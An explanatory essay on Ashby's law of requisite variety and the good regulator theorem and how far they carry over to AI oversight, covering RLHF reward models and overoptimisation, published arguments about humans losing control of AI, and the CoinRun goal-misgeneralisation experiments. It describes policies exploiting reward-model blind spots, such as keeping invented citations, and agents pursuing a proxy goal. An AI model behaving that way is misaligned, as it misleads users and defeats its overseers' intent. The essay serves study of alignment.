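# Where the analogy between Ashby's law of requisite variety and learned AI objectives breaks down

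## What Ashby's law says and how a model is trained on a learned reward

The law of requisite variety is a theorem that sets a minimum on how many different responses a regulator needs to hold some quantity steady against outside disturbances. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published it in 1956. A heater with a thermostat cannot keep a room at 20 °C through a heatwave, however good its sensor, because it has no way to cool the room. Management theorists adopted the law early, and so, more recently, have some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. They argue, roughly, that no human overseer or finite scoring system can govern a language model, because the model can produce far more kinds of behaviour than either can tell apart.

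Whether that follows depends on what one substitutes for Ashby's terms, and people have often been careless about this. *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of one of Ashby's later papers, says that many references to the law are only tenuously connected to what he wrote, or distort it. Ashby's original statement of the law, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), is worth reading and requires only a few pages and a logarithm.

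### Variety and constraint

Variety is the number of different elements an observer can distinguish in a set. The set c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve members and a variety of three. Ashby also measures variety in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the count, so that varieties can be added instead of multiplied. If a farmer can distinguish 8 breeds of chick (3 bits) and his wife can distinguish the sexes (1 bit), together they can sort chicks into 16 classes (4 bits).

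Variety depends on what the observer can distinguish. A two-armed semaphore with eight positions for each arm has 64 settings, but a distant observer who cannot tell one arm from the other sees only 36. The variety of a language model's behaviour likewise has no definite value until someone specifies the observer.

Real sets also tend to be smaller than they first look. British traffic lights have three lamps, which could show eight patterns, but they show only four. Ashby calls such a shortfall a constraint. He thought constraint mattered enormously, and wrote that an organism can adapt "just so far as the real world is constrained, and no further". If a language model writes answers of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, and every token can be chosen freely, its answers have a variety of about 8,300 bits. But almost all of those strings are gibberish that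 a trained model will practically never produce, and many of the rest differ only in ways that nobody cares about. The real figure is therefore far lower, though nobody knows by how much.

### The table game

Ashby explains regulation with a game. Two players, D and R, can both see a grid of letters. D picks a row, then R, knowing which row D picked, picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*.

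| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

R wins every time by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α, and row 3 with γ. R could just as easily force *b* or *c* every time.

Without column γ, R has only two responses. R can still get *a* in rows 1 and 2, but row 3 offers only *b* and *c*, so at least two different outcomes will occur if D tries every row. Changing the target does not help, because *b* is unavailable in row 2 and *c* is unavailable in row 1. With a single column, R has no choice, and every outcome occurs.

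In general, suppose that no outcome occurs twice in any one column. To get the same outcome in several rows, R must then use a different column for each row. With n columns, R can get the same outcome in at most n rows, so against m rows it cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below m/n. In the reduced game m/n is 3/2, so there must be at least two different outcomes.

### From the game to the law

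Ashby then returns from the game to regulation. D's moves become disturbances, R becomes the regulator, and the outcomes become values of an essential variable E, only some of which are acceptable. The grid represents the world and fixes which outcome follows from each pair of moves. For an aircraft on automatic pilot, E consists of yaw, pitch and roll. The disturbances include gusts, passengers moving about and uneven thrust from the engines, and R counters them with the ailerons and the rudder. A good regulator blocks the flow of variety from D to E, so the passengers cannot tell from the plane's motion whether it is windy outside.

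With varieties in bits, the division in the game becomes a subtraction:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Three disturbances have a variety of 1.58 bits and two responses have a variety of 1 bit, so the outcome has a variety of at least 0.58 bits, or 1.5 outcomes, as before. If V(D) is fixed, only a larger V(R) can lower this minimum. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety".

Counting gives a daily disturbance the same weight as a once-a-century one. To account for how often each disturbance occurs, Ashby proves the theorem again using entropy (H), Claude Shannon's measure of average uncertainty in bits. H(E|R) is the uncertainty that remains in E once R's move is known. The condition that no outcome repeats within a column becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that, given R's move, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance.

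1. The joint uncertainty of D and R splits in two ways, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
2. By the condition, the right-hand side is at most H(R) + H(E|R), which is the joint uncertainty of R and E.
3. A joint uncertainty never exceeds the sum of its parts, so this is at most H(R) + H(E).
4. Therefore H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The term H(R|D) measures the part of R's activity that does not depend on the disturbance, and it raises the lower bound on H(E). The bound is lowest when the disturbance fully determines the response, because H(R|D) is then zero. The bound becomes H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R), which has the same form as the one obtained by counting.

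A regulator that acts at random therefore has plenty of variety, but that variety does not help it regulate. The useful quantity is H(R) − H(R|D), the information about the disturbance that reaches the response. Ashby himself concluded that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby 1991, a reprint of a 1958 paper) compares this limit to Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. The disturbance corresponds to the noise and the regulator to the correction channel.

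One exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* uses the law to infer from successful control how varied the disturbances can be. A ship's telegraph can order one of nine speeds every five seconds, and its wheel can set one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together, they can transmit about 6.3 bits per second. Experience shows that these controls normally suffice, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that require distinct responses must normally amount to no more than that. Similarly, if a simple overseer succeeds with a complicated system, perhaps few of the complications needed separate responses.

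The law does not depend on experiment. Ashby compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. No AI system can therefore break or confirm it. A real case can show that somebody filled in the grid wrongly, or that the case could not be described by a grid at all.

### Enough responses, wrong answers

The theorem gives a necessary condition for regulation and nothing more. Consider a different grid, again without repeats in any column.

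| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | a | b | c |
| **2** | b | c | d |
| **3** | c | d | a |

R has three responses to three disturbances, so it has enough responses by Ashby's count. R still loses whenever D picks row 2, because that row contains no *a*. R can hold the outcome constant at *c*, but that is the wrong outcome. Ashby's proof gives the least variety in outcomes that R could achieve, "assuming that everything falls as favourably as possible", and actual conditions may be less favourable.

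Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, make the same point about their more elaborate version of the law. Comparing varieties can prove that a regulator must fail but cannot prove that it will succeed, because a system able to respond differently to each situation may still respond badly to all of them. They also warn against measuring variety as a single total, because a regulator needs enough variety at every scale on which it has to act. An army of ants, for example, may have more fine-grained variety than its surroundings and still be unable to move a large object unless the ants coordinate.

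More variety can even make regulation harder. In *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, the systems theorists Heylighen and Joslyn (1993) add a separate requirement that the regulator must know which of its actions fits which disturbance. The more actions it has to choose from, the more knowledge it needs. They connect this with a principle that Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A finer scale or a bigger scoring network gives the overseer of an AI system more possible responses, but doesn't ensure that the right score goes to the right output.

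### When one response suits many disturbances

The condition on repeats is a bigger problem for the alignment argument, and people who quote the law usually leave it out. Ashby's second grid has five disturbances (rows 1 to 5) and four responses (columns α to δ). The table below lists the rows in which each response produces each outcome.

| Response | Rows giving *a* | Rows giving *b* | Rows giving *d* |
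|---|---|---|---|
| **α** | 2 | 1 | 3, 4, 5 |
| **β** | 3, 5 | 4 | 1, 2 |
| **γ** | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | none |
| **δ** | 1, 3 | 4 | 2, 5 |

In every row, some response gives an *a*, so R can always win. R needs only two of the four responses to do this, γ for rows 1 to 4 and β for row 5. With two responses against five disturbances, the simple formula gives a minimum of 5/2 outcomes, hence three. It is wrong here because outcomes repeat within the columns of Ashby's grid.

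Ashby saw this and corrected for it. If an outcome can occur up to k times in a column, a single response can cover k disturbances, and the floor drops:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − log₂ k − V(R)

In Ashby's second grid, k is 4 because *a* appears four times under γ. The right-hand side of the bound is 2.32 − 2 − 1, which is below zero, so the bound no longer restricts anything. In the entropy version, a constant K accounts for such repetition.

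Heylighen and Joslyn write the law with that constant in place. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, their entry in a web encyclopedia of systems theory, has it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where K stands for buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances. Ashby's own example of passive defence is the tortoise's shell, which reduces a great variety of blows and bites to nothing much without the tortoise having to choose a response. Heylighen and Joslyn point out that the popular version of the law, on which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, ignores K and "does not hold in general". They give the case of a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons with just two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements, and gets by in quite a complex environment. Their correction is fair to the popular version and slightly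 unfair to Ashby, who had the constant in 1956.

A cash machine can handle ten thousand possible four-digit codes with two responses, accept and refuse, because "refuse" is correct for 9,999 of them. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam count two states of the environment as one if they do not require different responses. On that definition the disturbance has a variety of two, which the machine matches exactly. A naive reading of the law would count every code separately, compare 13.3 bits of disturbance with 1 bit of regulation, and wrongly conclude that the machine must fail.

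*Ashby Ch 11*, an online retelling of the chapter, wrongly equates the condition on repeats with R having full information about D. The condition describes the grid, whereas R's knowledge of D's move is a rule of the game. A regulator can have a hundred responses and no information about D's move, or need only two responses when it has perfect information.

### Training on a learned reward

Nobody has managed to define a helpful and honest answer the way programmers can define a win in chess. Developers instead train one network to predict people's judgements of answers, then use its predictions to train another. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made it standard for language models in 2022. It starts from a model that has already been trained to predict text and, usually, trained further on examples of good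 answers.

The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the best one. Developers ask for comparisons because people tend to agree more on which of two answers is better than on a score out of ten. Another AI model now often judges the answers instead.

**The reward model and its loss.** A second network, the reward model, takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). To fit it, developers normally assume that the chance of a judge preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

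P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For each comparison, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the judge preferred and y_l is the other one. If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher, it assigns the judge's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over many thousands of comparisons.

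The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A reward model therefore ranks answers, but its scores have no natural zero and no threshold for "acceptable". It has also learned only from the kinds of answers that were in the comparisons, so its score for a very different answer is an extrapolation.

**The policy update.** The language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a large number of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that answers scoring better than expected become more likely and answers scoring worse become less likely. Then the policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats. The method is attractive because people don't need to read any of these answers, so a limited number of human judgements can support far more training.

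**The KL penalty.** Left alone, the policy may drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The policy π is trained to maximise

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero if the policy is identical to the starting model, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. For a given reward model, the best possible policy π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ).

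Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. With λ at 1, the optimal policy gives that answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With λ at 0.1, it gives it about 22,000 times as often. If the reward model was wrong to score that answer higher, the second policy still gives it almost every time, which is the root of what researchers call overoptimisation.

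By 2025 and 2026, a learned reward was usually one of several sources of reward in training. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, developers reward the policy for a correct final answer or for code that passes its tests. For open-ended requests, many use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that another model applies to each answer. DeepSeek, for instance, trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with rule-based checks on reasoning problems and reward models for general requests. The leading companies publish little about their current mixtures, so the proportions are hard to state. They may not matter much here, because rubrics and test suites are also finite scoring systems.

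### How the two fit together

In the table game, R sees the disturbance and responds before any harm is done. Training on a reward looks more like what Ashby calls regulation by vetoer in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. The regulator receives only a "good" or "bad" signal about the state of the system it is coupled to. It keeps changing while the signal is "bad", so the whole cannot settle, and it stops when the signal turns "good". From outside, the pair seems to search for an acceptable state and then stay there. A two-valued signal can therefore steer a system with very many states, provided that the search has enough variety and goes on long enough. But Ashby builds the machine so that the signal is "good" in exactly the acceptable states, whereas a reward model has to learn from examples which states are acceptable, and it gets some of them wrong.

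In its simplest form, the analogy treats the policy's outputs as the disturbances, the reward model or human overseer as the regulator R, and conduct that the designers would accept as the essential variable E. An answer of 500 tokens has up to 8,300 bits of variety, while a score stored as a 16-bit number has at most 16, so by this calculation practically all of the variety gets through. Ashby once reasoned similarly about a human overseer. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany was commonly described as total, but that by the law it "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more", though he left it to the future to test whether this was true. Both calculations overlook that one response can suit many cases. The same score can be right for a million different bad answers, just as one decree can apply to a million people. It matters how many of the policy's outputs need *different* treatment,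 and whether the overseer can tell those apart.

Even after the counting is corrected, the analogy keeps some of Ashby's assumptions that may not hold for a trained model. One is that E is fixed before regulation begins. Ashby assumes throughout his book that "outside considerations have already determined what is to be the goal", such as the temperature a refrigerated room must keep. A policy has no such target quantity, only scores on the outputs it produced in training. Whatever tendency it forms from those scores will carry over into situations that nobody scored.

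The analogy also assumes that the disturbances don't depend on the regulator's weak points. In Ashby's account D "takes an arbitrary value", and in the entropy version disturbances arrive with certain frequencies. A regulator that fails on one row in a thousand does well against gusts of wind, because its failure on that row doesn't make the row more likely to come up. In training, however, the policy update moves towards whatever scores highest, including bad answers that the reward model overrates, so errors that were rare at first can become common.

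Finally, someone has to be able to list the rows, which are the disturbances. Ashby treats the disturbances, the grid and the acceptable outcomes as given, and the designer works out R from them. Developers have no such list for a language model. They know what people will ask it, and what it might answer, only through samples.

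## Three published uses of the law for AI, and how each fills in its terms

Writers who apply the law to AI disagree about what regulates what. In one published application, the AI's scoring rule is the regulator. In another, the AI's unanswered questions are the disturbances. In a third, the AI can be on either side of the regulating relationship.

### A utility function under attack

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, want society, with scientific help, to write down an explicit utility function U that assigns each case a number for how ethically desirable it is. They treat alignment as a security problem. An attacker who knows what most people find right and wrong looks for a case that U scores wrongly, or several cases that U ranks in an order most people would find unethical. The attacker's cases are the disturbances,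 U is the regulator, and the essential variable is whether U's verdicts agree with most people's.

They object that the usual utility functions leave out too much. Suppose U depends only on the state s′ in which an action ends, as in classical utilitarianism, and the description of that state records only who is alive. If one surgeon kills a patient by mistake and another does it on purpose, U gives both cases the same score because both patients are dead, and an attacker can exploit that.

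Aliman and Kester draw on the theory of dyadic morality by the psychologists Schein and Gray, which holds that people condemn an act more strongly the more they see an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. They conclude that U needs to depend on at least the starting state s, the action a, the end state s′ and the person x who is judging, so that U(s′) becomes Uₓ(s, a, s′). They argue that the formula should also include the judge's bodily feelings, surroundings and past experience, and that society should update the function regularly, as it holds elections. They admit that having people score every case this way would not scale.

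The argument is sound, but "more variety" describes its conclusion poorly. Even the crude U(s′) returns a number, so it can have any number of different responses. It lacks information about the disturbance because s′ omits whatever distinguishes the murder from the mistake, and this is Ashby's limit on the regulator as a channel of communication.

Aliman and Kester also measure U against the variety of human morality. But human morality determines which outcomes are acceptable, not which disturbances occur, and Ashby treats the acceptable outcomes as fixed before the game begins.

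### Human answers to an AI's open decisions

A 2023 post about requisite variety on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, treats humans as the regulator. It introduces the law with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a four-room flat. Each button on the remote control sends the robot to one room, so the owner knows without pressing any buttons that a three-button remote cannot send the robot to all four rooms.

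The post then gives a definition. Let Δ be the set of possible disturbances and A the set of possible actions, and let f(δ, α) be 1 if action α leaves things all right after disturbance δ, and 0 otherwise. For a finite set of disturbances Σ and a set of available actions B,

B controls Σ if, for every σ in Σ, there is some b in B with f(σ, b) = 1.

The requisite variety of Σ is the size of the smallest B that controls it. This definition is better than the popular slogan because it counts only the responses needed. Ashby's grid of five disturbances, which two responses can handle, has a requisite variety of two, as does the cash machine with its ten thousand codes. But the word "controls" overstates what the definition requires, which is only that B contain a right response. B can control Σ even if nobody knows which response to choose.

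For AI, the post imagines a team of people who supervise an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities or better. The AGI reports truthfully and notices every potential problem, and it asks the team whenever it is unsure of a decision. The open decisions are the disturbances and the team's answers are the responses. The post, which calls this part speculative, describes four ways things could go:

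1. The variety of the decisions outgrows what people can think through, and they lose control.
2. People enhance their own minds and keep up.
3. The system grows more complex, but the number of important decisions per day stays about the same.
4. People need to supply only a finite amount of information about what they want, after which the AGI needs no more monitoring.

In the fourth case, the required message could be fairly short if the AGI already thinks in concepts close to ours. If not, it could be about as long as a description of a whole human brain, and the AGI might end up consulting simulated people about its major decisions.

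These scenarios are mostly about speed, but the definition does not include time. If each decision needs only a yes or a no, two responses are enough to control Σ, however large it becomes, but the team runs short of time to work out which answer is right. Ashby could handle this by counting bits per second, as he did with the ship's telegraph. The relevant quantity is then how much the team must read and understand before it answers, and counting possible answers does not measure that.

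The post also says that we would be "extremely lucky" to get the third scenario, which seems too gloomy. The head of a firm with 100,000 employees does not make a thousand times as many decisions as the head of a firm with 100. Large organisations survive because subordinates settle most questions without asking. That works only if the subordinates have good judgement, and here the subordinate is the AGI. The post assumes that the AGI notices every problem and reports honestly, but getting it to do so is much of the difficulty of alignment.

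### Anyone who pursues a goal

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use the law much more broadly. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person, firm or country sets a goal and uses some system, Ashby's regulator, to reach it. The disturbances are whatever in the environment gets in the way. The goal takes the place of the essential variable, except that its owner can change it. Besides requisite variety, control needs the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned with the whole.

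Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. A boiler configured never to run at full power has less effective variety than intrinsic variety, so the house may get cold in a blizzard that the boiler could have handled. They say that Ashby's law is about effective variety. This fits the entropy version of the theorem, where H(R) depends on how the regulator actually behaves, though random variation in that behavior still does not help.

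The distinction is useful for language models because a model may be able to write malware but, after training, almost never do so. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which rules that keep a subsystem aligned usually reduce its effective variety, and so its ability to cope with surprises. Developers who train a model to refuse certain requests deliberately reduce its effective variety.

In this framework, an AI system can add to the regulator's variety, reduce it, or add to the disturbances. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, let medical researchers do analyses that were impossible before. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. It cut staff, then admitted it had gone too far and started hiring again. AI-written papers are a new disturbance for scientific archives, whose moderators used to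 be an adequate regulator but now can't check papers as fast as they arrive.

Chin and colleagues use "variety" so broadly that it covers almost any shortage. Their examples of insufficient variety include a weak heater, a fire hose that is too short and a political party that cannot afford advertisements. By Ashby's count, a heater with a thousand settings between 0 and 2 kilowatts has plenty of variety. It fails in a blizzard that requires 3 kilowatts because none of its settings is high enough, and adding more settings in the same range would not help.

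### Three meanings of "enough variety"

| | Disturbances (D) | Regulator (R) | Essential variable (E) | Enough variety means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliman and Kester** | An attacker's cases | The AI's utility function | Agreement with most people's moral judgement | Different scores wherever people judge differently |
| **LessWrong post** | Decisions the AI leaves open | A team of humans | Whether things are all right | A right answer available for every decision |
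| **Chin and colleagues** | Anything that hinders a goal | Whatever system pursues the goal | The goal, which can change | Enough power, speed and reach, used in practice |

Suppose a bank's chatbot refers any loan application it is uncertain about to staff. Staff can approve or refuse, so they have a right answer available for every application and pass the LessWrong test. If the chatbot's utility function gives a suitable loan and a ruinous one the same score, the chatbot fails Aliman and Kester's test. If staff answer only during office hours and customers apply at night, the bank may also lack enough variety by Chin and colleagues' standard. A claim that humans lack the requisite variety to control AI could refer to a failure of any of these three tests, and each failure has a different remedy.

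A short exchange on LessWrong shows how easily people skip this step. *The Queen's Dilemma*, a post about human agency, describes a chess game in which an AI plays White, and a human and a second AI share Black. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. If the human tells the AI partner to put winning first, it may box in the queen to limit the damage the human can do. The post lists Ashby's law among its influences, with the remark that it "suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems".

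A reader who knew the result about the minimum number of outcomes asked for an explanation. The reader guessed that the human was meant to be the regulator and the AI the disturber, and asked how capability related to variety. The author instead described an environment full of advanced AIs that disturbs something in human thought comparable to a species' genes. People need a channel of sufficient capacity to protect it. The author conceded that this might seem "a bit alien to the concept of control".

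The reply left the question about capability open, though chess suggests an answer. In any position, a beginner and the best chess program have the same legal moves, and the program wins because it chooses better ones. Capability is therefore different from variety, and a theorem about variety doesn't directly apply to "more capable systems". The boxed-in queen isn't a good example of the law either, because the human starts with enough moves and the partner takes them away, whereas no player in Ashby's game can alter the grid.

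### The good regulator theorem

The law of requisite variety is not enough for Aliman and Kester to show that a utility function must be a model of human ethical intuitions, so they also cite the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970) prove that theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, but it is narrower than the title suggests.

They consider a system with states S, a regulator with responses R, and outcomes Z. A fixed function ψ(R, S) says which outcome follows from each combination. The states occur with known, constant probabilities p(S), and a regulator is a rule p(R|S) that gives the probability of each response in each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), as small as possible. The proof is short:

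1. Suppose that, in some state, an optimal regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome z₂.
2. Shift a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the overall probabilities of z₁ and z₂ more unequal. This always lowers H(Z). With only two outcomes, for example, going from 60/40 to 70/30 lowers the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.88.
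3. The regulator was supposed to be optimal already, so this is a contradiction. In each state, all the responses that an optimal regulator uses must therefore lead to the same outcome.
4. Choosing among those responses at random achieves nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator uses just one response in each state.

The regulator's response is then a function of the system's state, which is all that "model" means in the theorem. A regulator that gives the same response in every state also satisfies the theorem if that response is optimal. The proof does not require the regulator to contain a map, a simulation or anything else that people usually call a model.

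### Low entropy and good outcomes

The definition of success is a more serious problem for applying the theorem to ethics. In the earlier grid with three responses but no *a* in row 2, a regulator can force *c* every time. Its outcome entropy is zero, so it is optimal by Conant and Ashby's definition, even though only *a* is acceptable. If the three rows are equally likely, a regulator that gets *a* in rows 1 and 3 and *c* in row 2 succeeds two times out of three, but its outcome entropy is 0.92 bits, so it is worse by the same definition. If the outcomes are "refused" and "answered", a chatbot that refuses every request would also count as perfectly regulated.

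Conant and Ashby also describe a criterion other than entropy, under which regulation succeeds if the outcome always falls within a set G of good events, such as safe landings at an airport. They chose entropy because it also works where outcomes can only be classified, like species of fish in a trawl, and they note that a mathematician can construct cases in which the criteria give different results. The choice of criterion hardly matters for a thermostat, whose designer has already chosen the temperature, but it matters in alignment because deciding what belongs in G is a large part of the problem.

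This undermines Aliman and Kester's use of the theorem. Under the theorem, the regulator's responses depend on the state of the system being regulated. Human moral intuitions are not that system. We would use them to identify which outcomes belong in G, and the proof never mentions G. Aliman and Kester did not need the theorem, since they also say that a utility function "trivially" has to be a model of human intuitions to avoid violating them.

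Assuming fixed probabilities p(S) is also a problem. Conant and Ashby allow them to drift slowly, as long as the regulator changes with them, but an attacker can change them abruptly. If a regulator can get an acceptable outcome in every state, the frequencies don't matter, but if it fails in even one, a competent attacker will choose that state every time. Training a policy against a reward model can shift the frequencies similarly, without any attacker.

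### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, called the original paper's title and summary the "most misleading" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he objects that a regulator that copies the system's state would count as a model of it, and that the regulator in the proof can see that state perfectly.

His first change gives the regulator only some evidence X about the state S, and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. Two pieces of evidence that imply the same probabilities for S then pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. Its response depends only on P(S|X), the probabilities it should assign to the states after seeing the evidence. It still need not calculate those probabilities internally, as long as it behaves as if it did.

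Wentworth adds a second stage to get an actual internal model. The regulator sees X, stores a summary M, and later receives information Y that determines which decision problem it faces. For example, a meteorologist might study today's readings and leave a note for a colleague, who will learn only tomorrow whether the client is a farmer, a pilot or a sailor. If the possible clients are varied enough, any two different forecasts will call for different advice to at least one of them, so the note must distinguish every forecast. The shortest such note contains nothing else. Likewise, the shortest sufficient summary M contains exactly the information in P(S|X), which is a model in the ordinary sense.

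The result requires optimal decisions, information that arrives in stages, a penalty for storing it, and later problems that are varied enough. Real neural networks meet these conditions only roughly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the result to imperfect observation and noisy outcomes. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start from artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent internal model. They treat the model as an interpretation that an observer can give of any agent that regulates successfully.

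Wentworth's version no longer rewards a constant bad outcome, provided that the utility function ranks that outcome low. But the theorem takes the utility function as given, so it cannot help anyone find the right one. The regulator has to model the state of the world just as much with a terrible utility function as with a good one.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an environment with n states and m possible actions in each, about which an observer initially knows nothing. They prove that learning which policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about how the environment works, or 20 bits for 10 states and 4 actions. This holds for any reward that is not constant across states, so an optimal policy that seeks out a disaster carries as much information about the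 environment as one that avoids it.

### Outputs that a scorer cannot tell apart

One part of the analogy carries over to learned rewards. If a reward model cannot distinguish two answers, it cannot reward one over the other. Suppose it receives only the text of an answer, and one answer cites a real court case while another cites an invented one that looks just as plausible. Both answers get the same score, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, even if judges who looked up the cases would nearly always choose the answer that cites the real one.

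The formula for the best possible policy shows what this does to training. The relative frequency of two answers to the same prompt is

π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = [π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] · e^((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/λ)

If the scores are equal, the last factor is 1, whatever the value of λ. If the starting model gives the invented case three times as often as the real one, the optimal model will too. Neither reducing the KL penalty nor scoring the same answers again with the same reward model will change this ratio.

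More generally, if a reward model can sort answers into only k groups but people's judgements call for more than k different scores, some answers that deserve different scores will get the same one. This is the kind of limit Ashby described, and it applies equally to a human overseer. It usually comes from what the scorer can see and understand, and rarely from the number of possible scores, since a 16-bit score can take up to 65,536 values. Developers can therefore loosen it by letting the scorer look up the citation, or by using a second scorer that checks something else.

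In practice, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities may still change during training. The policy uses the same weights for all its answers, so rewarding careful citations elsewhere might make the invented case less common, while rewarding confident legal prose might make it more common. When answers get the same reward, the policy's behaviour depends on its initial weights and on how it generalises from answers that got different rewards.

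## The CoinRun agent that learned the wrong goal

One regulator that Ashby describes in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* is a gas-heated egg incubator. It contains a capsule that swells as the air warms, which turns down the gas flame. Ashby notes that the desired temperature must be the state at which the whole device settles, so whoever builds the incubator builds the goal into it. The loop also runs for as long as the device does, so if someone leaves the door open in the third week, the flame goes up just as it would have on the first day.

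The capsule senses the temperature of the air, though, and what matters is the temperature of the eggs. Ashby's diagram shows the two separately, and the builder at least knows which one the capsule senses. Air temperature is a good proxy while the eggs are in the incubator, but if someone takes them out, the capsule will keep regulating the air in an empty incubator.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has neither a built-in goal nor a permanent feedback loop. When training ends, developers normally freeze the weights and stop computing the reward, so if training resembles Ashby's regulation by vetoer, the deployed policy runs without the vetoer. Companies monitor and retrain the models they release, but that loop is much slower, and no reward corrects a model while it is answering a user.

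### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple platform game for testing how well agents cope with levels they have not seen before. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original version, in which the character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and obstacles in between kill on contact. The agent earns a reward only for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can play a practically unlimited number of them.

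In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the game to test what an agent is trying to do. In their training levels, the coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random accessible place in each level. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

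*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, gives exact rates for an agent trained on 100,000 levels. With the coin in a random position, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. Both rates are high because a character crossing a level often runs into the coin by accident. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a hypothetical agent that could not see it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore simplifies slightly when it says that the agent "ignored the coin".

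The agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the character could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time. They also examined the critic, which estimates future reward during training and is the part of the agent that corresponds to the incubator's capsule, if any part does. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to its estimates.

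### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when a policy earns a low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some reward r′ other than the training reward r. To make "appears to optimise" precise, they compare two explanations of a path τ that the policy takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | r) · η(r), summed over possible rewards r

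p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over fixed rules d that optimise nothing

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or rule. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues could calculate both sums. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy that went to the goal's old location was an agent. For a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

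Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. A model misgeneralises its goal in a new setting if

1. it is capable of the intended task there, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform well,
2. its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
3. its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

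A model that stops working does not meet the third condition. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal or to want anything.

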